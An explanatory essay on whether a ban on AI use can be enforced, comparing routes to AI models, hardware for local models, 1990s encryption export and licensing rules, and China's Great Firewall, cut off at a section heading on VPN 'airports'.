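# Can a jurisdiction enforce a ban on AI use within its borders?

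## What a ban on AI use would have to stop

A ban on AI use is a legal rule that forbids people or organisations in a territory from using some or all artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It differs from a rule on building or selling AI, which binds only the companies that make or supply it. Most existing bans are narrow. Italy's data protection authority acted against the chatbot ChatGPT in 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025, and some police forces, government offices and schools forbid certain AI tools in their own work. Broader measures have also been debated. According to Mozilla's report on openly available models, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), "Washington debated a ban and declined it" in the summer of 2026.

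A ban on AI use is hard to enforce because people can keep using AI even if a company fully obeys a government order to stop serving the country. Customers can connect through a server abroad or buy access from a reseller. Others will run a downloaded model at home, without needing a company to provide the service.

Most people use a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers and answers requests over the internet. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, adjusted during training) anyone can copy and run on suitable hardware. An open-weight model running on the user's own computer is called a local model. Sokhansanj (2025), in *AI Goes Off the Grid*, draws the dividing line for regulation between hosted and local models. The provider of a hosted model can monitor use, refuse requests and set prices, so a state can give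 orders to the provider, whereas regulators cannot see local use.

### Five routes to a model

A person under a ban could reach an AI model by any of five routes. The routes differ in their intermediaries (companies a state can give orders to that stand between the user and the AI) and in the traces an investigator could later find.

| Route | Whom the state could order to act | Traces of use |
|---|---|---|
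| The provider's own website or app | The provider, app stores, network operators, payment firms | Account, stored conversations, card payments, connections to the provider's address |
| AI built into other software, such as a word processor or a bank's help desk | The software maker, or the organisation that bought the software | Contracts, licence records, the software maker's logs |
| A relay: a reseller's server that passes requests to a hosted model under the reseller's accounts | The reseller, online marketplaces, payment firms, the provider behind the relay | Payments to the reseller, connections to its server, the reseller's own logs |
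| A virtual private network (VPN): an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, which makes the user appear to be there | VPN companies, app stores, network operators, the provider | Encrypted traffic to a VPN server, a VPN subscription, the account with the provider |
| A local model | The repository that offers the download; afterwards nobody | A download record, files on the computer |

The usual tool on the first route is geoblocking, in which a provider uses a commercial database that matches internet addresses to countries and refuses connections that appear to come from a blocked country. A company with staff, revenue or assets in the country has good reason to comply. If it has none of these, the state must turn to firms that do have a presence there. App stores can remove the app, network operators can block the site, and banks can stop the payments.

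A state can more easily enforce a ban on software with AI inside it, because the firm that supplies the software is often local even when the model is foreign. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance—Part 2* that countries without major AI developers can still enforce rules on the businesses that adapt models for customers. The country has jurisdiction over those businesses and can sanction them without help from abroad, and a firm that obeys has a motive to act against a competitor that does not. They expect much less success against the foreign companies that supply the models. Their argument concerns regulation in general and includes no measurements, but it applies fairly well to bans. The ban would also have to define which software it covers, since a clerk whose email program suggests replies may be using a banned system without knowing it.

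A VPN defeats geoblocking by changing the user's apparent location. Software on the user's computer encrypts each request and sends it to a server in another country, which forwards it to the AI provider. The provider's logs then record the VPN server's address. The user's network operator can see that encrypted traffic is going to that server, but little else. To block VPNs, a state needs up-to-date lists of VPN servers or deep packet inspection, which examines the content and pattern of traffic as it passes. Both methods also catch the VPNs that companies use to connect staff to office networks. Even with a VPN, the user may need a telephone number or payment card from a country that the provider serves.

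A relay lets customers use an AI model without their own account with the provider. They pay a reseller, who sends their requests through an account it already holds. This is why a market in relays has grown up in China. The provider's records show one busy account but not the customers' names, and if the provider closes that account, the reseller can open another. Customers give up some privacy, because the reseller can read and keep every request.

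The state's one good opportunity to stop the use of a local model comes before the download. Hugging Face, an American repository, is the best-known source of open-weight models, and a government could order it to withhold files or order network operators to block it. Once a copy is inside the country, people can pass it on by memory stick and run it offline, so the state would have to search their computers to find it.

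### Four kinds of ban

The number of these routes that matter depends on what the ban targets. A ban on all use has to deal with every one. It also needs a definition of AI that excludes spam filters and phone cameras, because otherwise much of the population would break the ban by accident.

A ban on one provider is far simpler to order because it targets a single company. Its weakness is displacement, in which users move to another service that does not obey the ban. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in early 2025, has open weights, and Sokhansanj points out that anyone with enough servers can host it. Blocking DeepSeek's own website therefore leaves the same model available elsewhere, sometimes from a host the government does not object to.

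Some bans forbid a purpose, such as making sexual images of real people, but leave the tool legal. Network operators cannot enforce such a ban, because forbidden and permitted requests travel in the same encrypted stream. Providers of hosted models can refuse forbidden requests, but someone running a model locally can modify it so that it no longer refuses. Enforcement then tends to begin with the output, because a victim, a school or the police may notice an image that circulates. Nobody has reason to investigate if the output never leaves the user's computer.

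The remaining kind of ban applies to a class of user, such as children or civil servants. Whoever enforces it has to tell members of the class from everyone else. An employer can do this easily, because it knows its staff and manages their computers. A public website cannot identify children without also checking adults.

### Measuring enforcement

Enforceability is a matter of degree, because no ban stops all use and few have no effect at all. One measure is the fall in use. Suppose a million people use a chatbot before a ban, and the provider then geoblocks the country. The provider now records no users there, a fall of 100 per cent. If 300,000 of the original users still connect by VPN, the true fall is 70 per cent. If another 200,000 have moved to a rival chatbot, the number of people using AI has fallen by only 50 per cent. A fall of 70 per cent may satisfy a government worried about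 how one company handles data, but if the aim is to reduce AI use overall, the relevant figure is 50 per cent.

It also matters who stops using AI, because a ban that deters most pupils but few fraudsters may look successful in total usage figures and still fail at its purpose. The third measure is the ban's drawbacks: public money spent on inspection, disruption to lawful services, intrusion into private computers, and the loss of any benefits of the banned tool.

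A simple rule helps to predict who will stop. It is a reduced form of the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, and it assumes that a person keeps using the tool if

benefit > friction + (chance of punishment × penalty).

Friction means the time, money, skill and risk that a restriction adds to use without making it impossible. Legal risk appears only in the second term of the sum here, to keep punishment separate from friction. The dollar figures that follow are invented monthly amounts.

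A casual user asks a chatbot for recipes and help with letters, and values it at $5. Getting around the ban takes a VPN subscription and some effort, which together come to $8. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $200 fine adds an expected 20 cents. Since $5 is less than $8.20, this person stops using the chatbot, and would do so even if there were no risk of punishment.

A freelance programmer who earns $40 an hour and saves ten hours a month with the same tool gains $400. Friction is higher, at $40, because the programmer also needs a foreign payment card. A 1 per cent chance of a $1,000 fine adds $10, so the benefit is eight times the total cost of $50. To deter the programmer through punishment alone, the state would have to raise the expected penalty above $360. It would have to catch the programmer in more than 36 months out of 100 at the present fine, or raise the fine above $36,000 at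 the present rate of detection.

A legal substitute reduces what a person gains by breaking the ban. If a permitted chatbot does $370 worth of the same work, the banned one adds only $30, which is less than $50, so the programmer switches. A ban on one provider can therefore work on people who would disobey a ban on all AI use.

The rule does not account for the many people who obey a law because it is the law, or for how few people know their real chance of being caught. It also understates the pressure on organisations, which keep records and employ potential witnesses. If each of 500 employees had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the firm in a given year, there would be a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one would report it. A large company can therefore expect to be discovered, unlike a person working alone.

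### What a home computer can run

Local models deserve a closer look, because they can bring both friction and the chance of punishment close to zero. Memory sets the limit. To run at a useful speed, a model's parameters must sit in fast memory, ideally in that of the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic. The space they need is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

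Developers commonly release models with 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 30 billion parameters takes 60 gigabytes (GB). Users shrink it by quantisation, which rounds each parameter to fewer bits and somewhat reduces the model's quality. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes about 15 GB.

The actual memory requirement is somewhat higher, because common 4-bit formats keep some parameters at greater precision and the model needs working space that grows with the length of the conversation. Owen (2026), in *Local LLMs on a 16GB M4 Mac*, puts this working space at about 1.1 GB for one model of 9 billion parameters and 4.6 GB for another of 8 billion, both at 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The operating system also needs memory. On an Apple computer with 16 GB, the GPU can by default use about 11.5 to 12.7 GB, depending on the system version. Owen concludes that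 models of 9 to 12 billion parameters are the largest that are practical on such a machine.

Larger models require a gaming computer or an expensive laptop. According to Ganglani's *Local LLM Hardware Guide 2026* (2026), a graphics card with 8 GB of memory holds a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one with 24 GB holds a model with 32 billion at 4 bits, and a model with 70 billion takes 48 GB or more. The top-ranked of the 116 models in LLMCheck's *Local LLM Leaderboard for Mac* (2026) has 35 billion parameters and needs a Mac with 24 GB. Manufacturers have also begun to sell computers designed for local AI. Ackerman's *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (2026) reports that the best versions come with 128 GB. By the formula, that is enough for about 200 billion parameters at 4 bits, with some room to spare.

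Software is no longer much of a barrier to running AI locally. Hunt (2026), in *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, describes getting a model running on a laptop in about five minutes. One technology journalist's experience is weak evidence about the general public, but it suggests that the task takes much less skill than it used to.

People disagree about how good these small models are. *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か？* (2026), an article on the Japanese local AI site Local Model Watch, relays scores that a forum user took from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests. Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model released in August 2026 that fits on a 24 GB card, scored 153, while Claude Opus 4.5, a leading hosted model released just under nine months earlier, scored 152. Other users replied that Qwen gets stuck in loops of second-guessing, and that open-weight models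 fall well short on specialised engineering work.

The complaints have some support. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found in August 2025 that models running on a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could match the best models of 6 to 12 months before. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. Mozilla, using a different index in September 2026, put the best model that runs on one GPU 23 points below the overall leader, and the best that runs on one server 10 points below.

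### Why the best open models stay out of the house

The strongest open-weight models come much closer to the hosted ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by counting the days back to when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models could be further behind the true frontier.

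The lag also varies with the skill and the test. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, compared with an average of four months for general ability in an estimate from May. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had reported a lag of four to seven months on the institute's own cybersecurity tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train on, and four to six months on public ones. Three months is therefore a low estimate of how much progress a user gives up by switching to the best open model.

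Running that model takes much more hardware than downloading it. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives the size of its files as about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, and warns readers that they often can't run a model they can download. Even the 4-bit version would fill the memory of about sixty 24 GB graphics cards, or eleven of the new 128 GB computers, not counting the working memory needed to run it.

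All of Kimi's parameters must stay within quick reach, even though only about 104 billion are active at any one moment. Kimi has a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through a small selection of the model's parts. This reduces the arithmetic, but the selection changes from token to token. At 4 bits, the active parameters take up 52 GB. A fast disk that reads 10 GB a second would need about five seconds to load them for a single token, and a page of text runs to several hundred tokens. Smaller models of this design run better on home computers because their idle parts fit in ordinary memory, which is cheaper than GPU memory. One user in the discussion that Local Model Watch describes runs a 38-billion-parameter model with a 12 GB graphics card and 64 GB of ordinary memory.

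Anyone who wants to use a model of Kimi's size therefore needs a data centre, or an account with somebody who has one. This means users again depend on an intermediary with an address, an electricity bill and paying customers. The state can inspect a data centre within its borders. If the data centre is abroad, users must connect over the internet and are exposed to the same network blocks and payment controls as any other customer of a hosted model.

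The freelance programmer's example shows how the routes interact. Using the banned tool through a VPN leaves a surplus of $350 a month after friction and legal risk. Suppose that a local model can do $250 worth of the work each month, and that a $2,500 graphics card spread over 25 months, plus electricity, costs $120 a month. The local model's surplus is $130, so the programmer stays with the VPN. If the state then attacks VPNs until friction on that route reaches $300 a month, the VPN surplus drops to $90 and the programmer buys the card. The state has made the tool worse and more expensive for this user, but it has also moved the work to a machine it cannot observe.

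For a casual user, running a model locally may be cheaper than using a VPN from the start. A small model on a laptop they already own might be worth only $3 a month to them, but if setup really takes five minutes, they would value the effort saved by skipping it at less than that. By the rule, someone who would never pay for a VPN should therefore keep using AI through a local model, provided they know local models exist and care enough to try one.

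## Encryption software in the 1990s: US export controls and France's licensing rule

In the 1990s, governments tried to control encryption software, which people could copy and run at home. The software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use any encryption they liked. France required official permission to use strong encryption inside the country, so its rule is the closer parallel to a ban on AI use.

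### Key length

Both countries measured encryption strength mainly by the length of the key in bits. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try. The table shows how long a computer testing a billion keys a second would take to try them all.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
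| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years |

A million such computers could try every 56-bit key in 72 seconds. Trying every 128-bit key would take them several hundred thousand times the age of the universe. A government that allowed 40-bit keys and restricted 128-bit ones therefore permitted encryption that its intelligence agency could break.

Some of the people who made the rules did not understand these numbers. General Jean-Louis Desvignes, a former head of the French licensing office, described the period in a lecture published by ARCSI (2010), a French association of cryptography specialists. He recalled an expert telling officials that breaking a 40-bit key was like emptying a washbasin with a thimble, a 56-bit key a bathtub, and a 128-bit key the ocean. The comparison understated the difference, because if a 40-bit key is a ten-litre basin,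 a 128-bit key is more than two million oceans.

### The American export rules and PGP

Lawyers Altman and McGlone traced strict US controls on encryption exports back nearly half a century. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the State Department kept products with keys longer than 40 bits on the Munitions List, its register of controlled weapons, until 1996. President Clinton then moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Its rules let companies export some 56-bit products if they submitted a plan to develop key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key.

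Companies and programmers had to apply for a licence to export anything stronger. Officials considered whether each export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, who had no deadline. The applicant could not challenge the final decision in court. Posting a program on the internet counted as an export unless the publisher took steps to prevent foreigners from accessing it.

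On 5 June 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which Giacomello describes as the first popular encryption software based on public-key cryptography. Each user has a public key, which anyone may know, and a matching private key. PGP encrypts a message with a new random key, then encrypts that key with the recipient's public key. Only the recipient's private key can recover the random key. Two strangers can therefore write to each other securely without first meeting to agree on a secret key.

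PGP was free and soon spread abroad. US authorities opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann for publishing it and closed the case in 1996 without bringing charges. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it could not have removed the copies already on foreign computers.

Later versions of PGP left the United States legally as printed books. The export rules exempted books, even those full of source code, the human-readable text of a program. The newsletter lambda (1998) reported how Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, used this exemption. People outside the United States scanned published books of PGP source code, and a Swiss firm, CnLab, turned the scanned text back into a working program. CnLab's managing director told the newsletter that US officials would not have accepted a Network Associates company doing this work. The government had reserved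 the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, but the main exemption stayed in place.

### Bernstein, Junger and the change of January 2000

The distinction between paper and disk was also disputed in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials replied that he needed one for the source code, for a set of instructions in English and even for an academic paper about the method. They dropped the claim about the paper in 1995, after he sued.

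In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint on speech, meaning that they required people to get official permission before publishing. The judges objected to the officials' almost unlimited discretion and to the weak procedural safeguards. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* recounts that the court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government changed its rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the district judge. The case ended in 2003 without a ruling against the new rules.

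Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department decided that four of the five programs he submitted were subject to export controls. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but he would need a licence to export an electronic copy that included controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It added that national security can outweigh free speech, and sent the case back to the lower court to consider Junger's challenge under the amended rules.

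The government had issued those amendments in January 2000. Companies could now export mass-market products with strong encryption after a technical review, and programmers could post open source code if they notified the authorities. Some controls remained, but most of the barrier to selling to ordinary foreign customers was gone. FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products* criticized the rules for their long, convoluted definitions of familiar terms such as "publicly available".

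The litigation put pressure on the government, but no final judgment forced it to relax the export controls. Software companies were also losing business abroad, where strong encryption was already easy to find.

### What spread and what companies shipped

The best count of foreign encryption products comes from George Washington University, where Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues found 805 products made in 35 countries outside the United States (*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, 1999). That was 149 more than in December 1997, and the researchers found the additions in only about three weeks. They judged foreign products to be as good on average as American ones.

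Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, partly funded the survey. The survey counted products rather than users, and only 167 of the 805 products definitely used algorithms that it classed as strong. It also could not separate the effect of the controls from the general growth in demand for internet security. These limitations matter little to whether foreigners could get strong encryption, because a determined user needed only one good program and there were at least 167.

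Some foreign firms grew because of the American limit. A report to the Commerce Department, which Hoffman and colleagues reprinted, described Brokat, a German company that had barely existed four years earlier. Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than the export versions of American browsers did, and it came to hold half of the European market for internet banking software. American companies also bought encryption firms abroad and kept their staff there so that they could ship products from countries with looser rules.

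The controls had much more effect on the software ordinary people received. The export versions of the two leading browsers, Netscape Navigator and Microsoft Internet Explorer, used 40-bit keys. A foreign bank could strengthen the connection with an add-on such as WebSecure, from the Irish and British company Baltimore Technologies, which sent web traffic through its own 128-bit program. This took money and some knowledge of the problem, and most people used the browser they had.

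A 1996 US government study, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets, but that export controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their general products. In 2001 the U.S. Department of Commerce argued that export controls could be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. The department was defending its own rules, but its argument was reasonable for mass-market software, where a rule that bound a few large companies could weaken encryption for millions of people.

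That weakness outlasted the rule. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method. Websites in the 1990s had to support weak "export" methods to serve foreign browsers, and many still supported them long after 2000. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited this. An attacker between the browser and the website could interfere with this agreement step and make both sides use a 512-bit public key, the old export limit.

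Public keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table, because mathematical shortcuts can break them without trying every value. By 2015 anyone could break a 512-bit key of the kind used in FREAK within hours, for about $100 of rented computing. The US policy was meant to help the country's intelligence agencies, but fifteen years after the government gave it up, American websites still had the security hole it created, and the attacks worked against Americans as well as foreigners.

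### France required permission at home

Under a 1939 decree, France for decades classed encryption equipment as war material and forbade its private use unless the government made an exception. A telecommunications law of December 1990 replaced this with a licensing system. *Confidentialité et cryptographie en entreprise* (Barel, 2007) explains that products that could only confirm a sender's identity or detect tampering had to be declared. Anything that could keep a message secret needed prior authorisation from the prime minister. The SCSSI, the central service for the security of information systems, handled applications.

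Many programs could both verify who had sent a message and encrypt it. In 1995 the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers, a public college in Paris, asked to use PGP only to verify the senders of messages on its internal network. According to lambda, the SCSSI refused because PGP could also encrypt the messages. A ban on some uses of AI would face the same difficulty whenever one model could do both permitted and forbidden tasks.

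The SCSSI mostly kept strong encryption away from civilians. The computer specialist Bortzmeyer complained in 1995 that the law reserved strong encryption for soldiers, police officers and, to some extent, bankers, and shut out universities and small businesses. Desvignes recalled that the police began to oppose every application, even from organisations working for the defence ministry. The police could not break 40-bit keys themselves in 1995 and no longer wanted to rely on military colleagues to do it.

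But the state could not simply keep encryption out of commerce. *Crypto in Europe*, a paper from the same period, pointed out that most encryption systems in use were meant to prevent fraud in cash machines, prepayment electricity meters and satellite television decoders. Their operators had enough influence to make restrictions a problem for governments. France eventually exempted bank cards, television decoders, mobile phones and several other kinds of equipment from its formalities.

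A French law of July 1996 was meant as a compromise. It let people use encryption freely with keys of up to 40 bits. They could use stronger products if an approved company, called a trusted third party, held their keys and would give them to the authorities on a lawful request. Using stronger encryption without this arrangement still required individual authorisation.

PGP fitted badly into this scheme because it encrypts each message with the recipient's public key. When a French user wrote to someone in Germany, the police needed the recipient's private key to read the message. Patrick Forsans, who led a French group campaigning for encryption, told lambda that foreigners would not deposit their keys in France. The government could have required software to make a second copy of each message key for the French authorities, but people would have had to replace the programs they already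 had.

The detailed rules did not appear until early 1998. The telecommunications regulator complained that nobody had studied whether the third parties would be financially viable, although Desvignes said about twenty candidates had come forward. In January 1999 the government announced it would abandon the compulsory deposit of keys, and in March it raised the limit for free use from 40 to 128 bits. Individuals could use 128-bit products at home without any formality, and companies could use them if the supplier had declared the product. A June 2004 law removed the remaining restrictions on use.

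### Enforcement against French users

On paper, the French penalties were heavy. Barel gives a fine of 6,000 to 500,000 francs, one to three months in prison, or both, and possible confiscation of the equipment. But Michel Terrot, a member of parliament, said in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 40077*, from 1996, that unauthorised supply or use was only a fifth-class offence, the top grade of minor offence in French law. He thought this far too light to deter a terrorist or drug trafficker, while honest internet users could not legally publish their PGP keys.

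Evidence of enforcement against private users is scarce, and no French prosecution of someone for using PGP at home became well known. Another member of parliament, Patrice Martin-Lalande, said in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 21359* in 1998 that many in the market seemed to ignore the rules completely and that unapproved products were spreading quickly, including among the general public. He was arguing for liberalisation and gave no figures. In its reply, the government did not dispute his account and said the limit had already gone up.

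The rule from the previous section helps explain why users took the risk. If the chance of being caught was one in 100,000 a year, even the maximum fine of 500,000 francs added an expected cost of only 5 francs a year, less than a dollar at the time. That chance is invented, but the real one must have been small for somebody who downloaded PGP at home and sent a few private messages.

An institution had much more to fear. In 1998 the networking staff of the University of Technology of Compiègne set up a public server for downloading PGP, believing that the new rules allowed it because PGP could confirm a sender's identity. The SCSSI warned them that distribution without authorisation was illegal, and the staff told the international PGP network that they risked arrest. The server closed after about six weeks. French users could still download PGP from servers in other European countries,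 so the closure did more to frighten universities than to keep the software out of France.

After users were free to encrypt, suppliers of confidential encryption still had to declare their products. Barel estimates that the technical file could take a specialist engineer several weeks. In 2002 the French chapter of the Free Software Foundation Europe obtained authorisation to supply GnuPG, a free alternative to PGP, which the Fédération Informatique et Libertés welcomed in *Cryptographie* (2002). In 2024 French prosecutors included undeclared encryption services in their case against Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram. A speaker in the Internet Society's *Encryption Arrested* described the declaration requirement as an old law that had rarely been applied. The charge concerned a company's service, so prosecutors could bring it without searching users' homes. Britain's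 later orders to Apple over encrypted backups also concerned a company's service.

Desvignes thought the French system could have worked. In his view, American business interests lobbied against it, French ministers misunderstood the technology, and other governments waited to see what would happen when they should have helped. He also thought its collapse drove intelligence agencies back to secret arrangements with software companies, which favoured the countries where those companies were based.

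He had designed much of the system, so he had reason to blame its defeat on others. International support would have made it easier to license commercial products. But by 2000, the civil liberties group EPIC found that most countries did not restrict the use of cryptography, and France probably could not have persuaded them all. Even with international support, people would still have had free copies of PGP on their computers.

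### From encryption code to model weights

An AI model's parameters, also called its weights, are a file that people can copy as they copied PGP. The file is much larger, but connections are also faster, so a home user today can download a useful local model about as easily as people once downloaded PGP. PGP fitted on a 1.44-megabyte floppy disk. A 14,400-bit-per-second modem, which was fast in 1991, took about 14 minutes to transfer a full disk. A home connection of 100 million bits per second can download the 15-gigabyte model from the previous section in 20 minutes.

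The largest open-weight models are harder to run. A user could download the 1.4-terabyte version of Kimi K3.1 Pro in 31 hours on the same connection, but would need a small data centre to run it. By contrast, PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer and gave private citizens encryption that no government could break by trying every key. There was no stronger version that only large companies could afford to run. A state that has lost control of the best AI models' files can still control the machines that run them.

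The high cost of training leading AI models also makes their development easier to control than that of encryption software. One programmer could write PGP using published mathematics, and hundreds of companies around the world made similar products. Training a leading AI model takes many millions of dollars' worth of computing, so far fewer organisations can do it, and a government could watch or license them much more easily than it could every programmer. This gives it some power over future models if their developers are within its reach. The leading open-weight model comes from China, so a European or American ban on publishing weights would not stop the next one.

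In other respects AI is harder to control than encryption was. People used PGP mainly to send messages, and each encrypted email began with a line of plain text that identified it, so anyone who intercepted the email could see that the sender had used PGP. A local model can write a letter or check a program without sending anything, and its output may look like any other text. Encrypted email also required a correspondent with compatible software, so PGP became much less useful to a person if a ban scared off most of their friends. A local model works just as well if nobody else in the country uses one.

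A state enforcing an AI ban regains some advantage as downloaded models age. A good encryption program from the 1990s could protect messages for decades, because nobody could try all its possible keys. An AI model also keeps working, but people may lose interest in it as hosted models improve. If a government cut off new downloads, its citizens would be left with older models, which might still satisfy someone who wants help with letters but would frustrate a programmer.

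American courts might treat weights differently from code too. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit stressed that source code is meant for humans to read and can express an idea. Weights are billions of numbers that no programmer reads that way, so they look more like object code, the machine-readable form of a program. But researchers publish weights to share their work, and the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger* that a practical function does not by itself remove constitutional protection. Neither court decided how to treat weights, or whether a state may punish someone for running a model at home. The status of weights matters more now that the US government has used export controls on AI models, as it did in 2026.

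## China's website filtering and how users respond

China controls access to foreign websites at the network, where data enters and leaves the country, whereas France and the United States tried to control encryption software mainly through its suppliers. The Chinese government can give orders directly to websites based in China. It has no jurisdiction over foreign websites, so it uses a filtering system known as the Great Firewall to block some of them. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports that 161 of the world's 1,000 most visited websites were blocked during its study period of 2015 to 2017, including Google, YouTube and Facebook.

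### How the firewall stops a connection

A browser opens a foreign page in several stages, and the firewall can interfere at each one. The browser first sends the site's name to a name server, which returns a numerical internet address. This request is usually unencrypted. If it is for a blocked site, the firewall sends a false answer that arrives before the real one, and the browser connects to the wrong address.

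Users can avoid the false answer if they encrypt the look-up or already have the right address. The false answers also disrupt connections outside China, because some foreign look-ups cross Chinese networks. *Large-scale Spatiotemporal Characterization of Inconsistencies in the World's Largest Firewall* (2014) reports that researchers demonstrated this disruption by sending look-ups to several million addresses in China.

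When the browser has the right address, routers can discard everything it sends there. The website's operator can move the site to a new address, which the censors then have to find. Small websites often share an address with a hosting company's other customers, so blocking one site's address can cut off many unrelated sites.

The firewall can be more selective by reading the site's name and cutting the connection if the site is on its blocklist. Almost all websites now encrypt their traffic with a standard called TLS, but the browser's opening message usually gives the name in plain text so that a server hosting several sites can present the right one. Newer versions of TLS can encrypt the name too, if both browser and website support this. In 2020 China began to block connections that used an early form of this protection, regardless of the site.

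Encryption has also made the filter less precise. In 2014 the firewall blocked only certain political pages of Chinese-language Wikipedia. Wikipedia encrypted all its pages in 2015, after which the firewall could identify the site but not the page being visited. China has blocked the entire Chinese edition since that year.

### Finding the proxy servers

A VPN gets past all three methods because its encryption hides the look-up, the real destination and the site's name. A proxy, a server that forwards traffic in much the same way, also gets past them. To block these tools, the firewall has to identify their servers.

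One method is active probing. When the firewall detects suspicious traffic to a foreign server, it connects to that server itself and sends test messages. If the server replies as a proxy would, the firewall blocks it. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu, Sippe and colleagues, 2023) describes how this worked from May 2019 against Shadowsocks, a popular type of proxy. The firewall chose which servers to probe by the length and apparent randomness of the first data packet in a connection.

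Probing should disrupt little harmless traffic, because the firewall checks a server before blocking it. But probing misses proxies that don't reveal what they are when an unknown client connects. Developers redesigned Shadowsocks and similar tools to behave this way, and servers running them went unblocked from September 2020 until November 2021.

On 6 November 2021 users in China reported that these proxies had stopped working. Shadowsocks encrypts every byte it sends, including the first, so its traffic has no recognisable opening. It looks like random data, and the firewall had started to block traffic for looking random. Wu and colleagues worked out the rules by sending specially made packets from servers in China to servers in the United States and recording which ones led to a block. The firewall let a connection through if its first packet met any of these conditions:

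- its bytes contained on average no more than 3.4 or at least 4.6 ones
- its first six bytes were printable characters
- more than half of its bytes were printable characters
- it had a run of more than 20 printable characters
- it began like TLS or ordinary unencrypted web traffic.

A byte consists of eight ones and zeros, so random bytes contain four ones on average. The opening TLS message from Google's Chrome browser averaged only 1.56 ones per byte. The firewall counted English letters, digits and common punctuation as printable characters, but not Chinese characters. If a packet met none of the conditions, the firewall discarded everything the user sent to that port of the server for up to three minutes.

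To estimate the harm to ordinary traffic, the researchers applied these rules to a record of 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado, where they expected almost no proxy use. The rules would have blocked 0.6 per cent of the connections. Because proxies are rare, even this low rate can block more harmless connections than proxy connections. If 1,000 of every million connections led to a proxy, a rule that caught all of them and 0.6 per cent of the rest would block 1,000 proxy connections and 5,994 harmless ones.

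The firewall reduced this damage by inspecting only traffic to certain data centres, mostly ones where anybody can rent a server. Of 5.5 million foreign addresses that the researchers tested, 98 per cent were unaffected. Even at the affected addresses, the firewall blocked only about 26 per cent of the connections that broke its rules. One proxy connection therefore had a 74 per cent chance of getting through, but opening one web page can take ten connections, and the chance of all ten getting through was only 5 per cent (0.737¹⁰). Partial blocking thus made the proxy almost useless while letting most other traffic through.

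On 13 January 2022, Wu and colleagues sent developers a simple way around the rules, which was to begin each connection with a few bytes that met one of the conditions. Three developers had added it to their software by the next day, and it still worked in February 2023. In a later talk with the same title, Wu said that this kind of blocking ended on 15 March 2023 and that another kind, aimed at proxies that use TLS, had begun in October 2022.

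The dates follow the political calendar. The 2021 blocking began two days before a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee and ended two days after the national legislature's annual session in 2023. Chen and Yang note that the government interrupts some cheaper VPNs during the legislature's session each March. They think the government could disrupt circumvention tools much more thoroughly but holds back because many businesses in China rely on them.

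More recent leaks suggest that the firewall has become better at telling VPNs apart. In September 2025, more than 500 GB of files leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells filtering systems to other governments. The files described equipment for recognising and blocking individual VPN services. The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reported in its July 2026 digest that further leaked documents showed a significant upgrade that lets the firewall identify which VPN a person is using. Its summary gives no error rates. Identifying the VPN would let censors see which services still work and concentrate on those.

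### The market in "airports"

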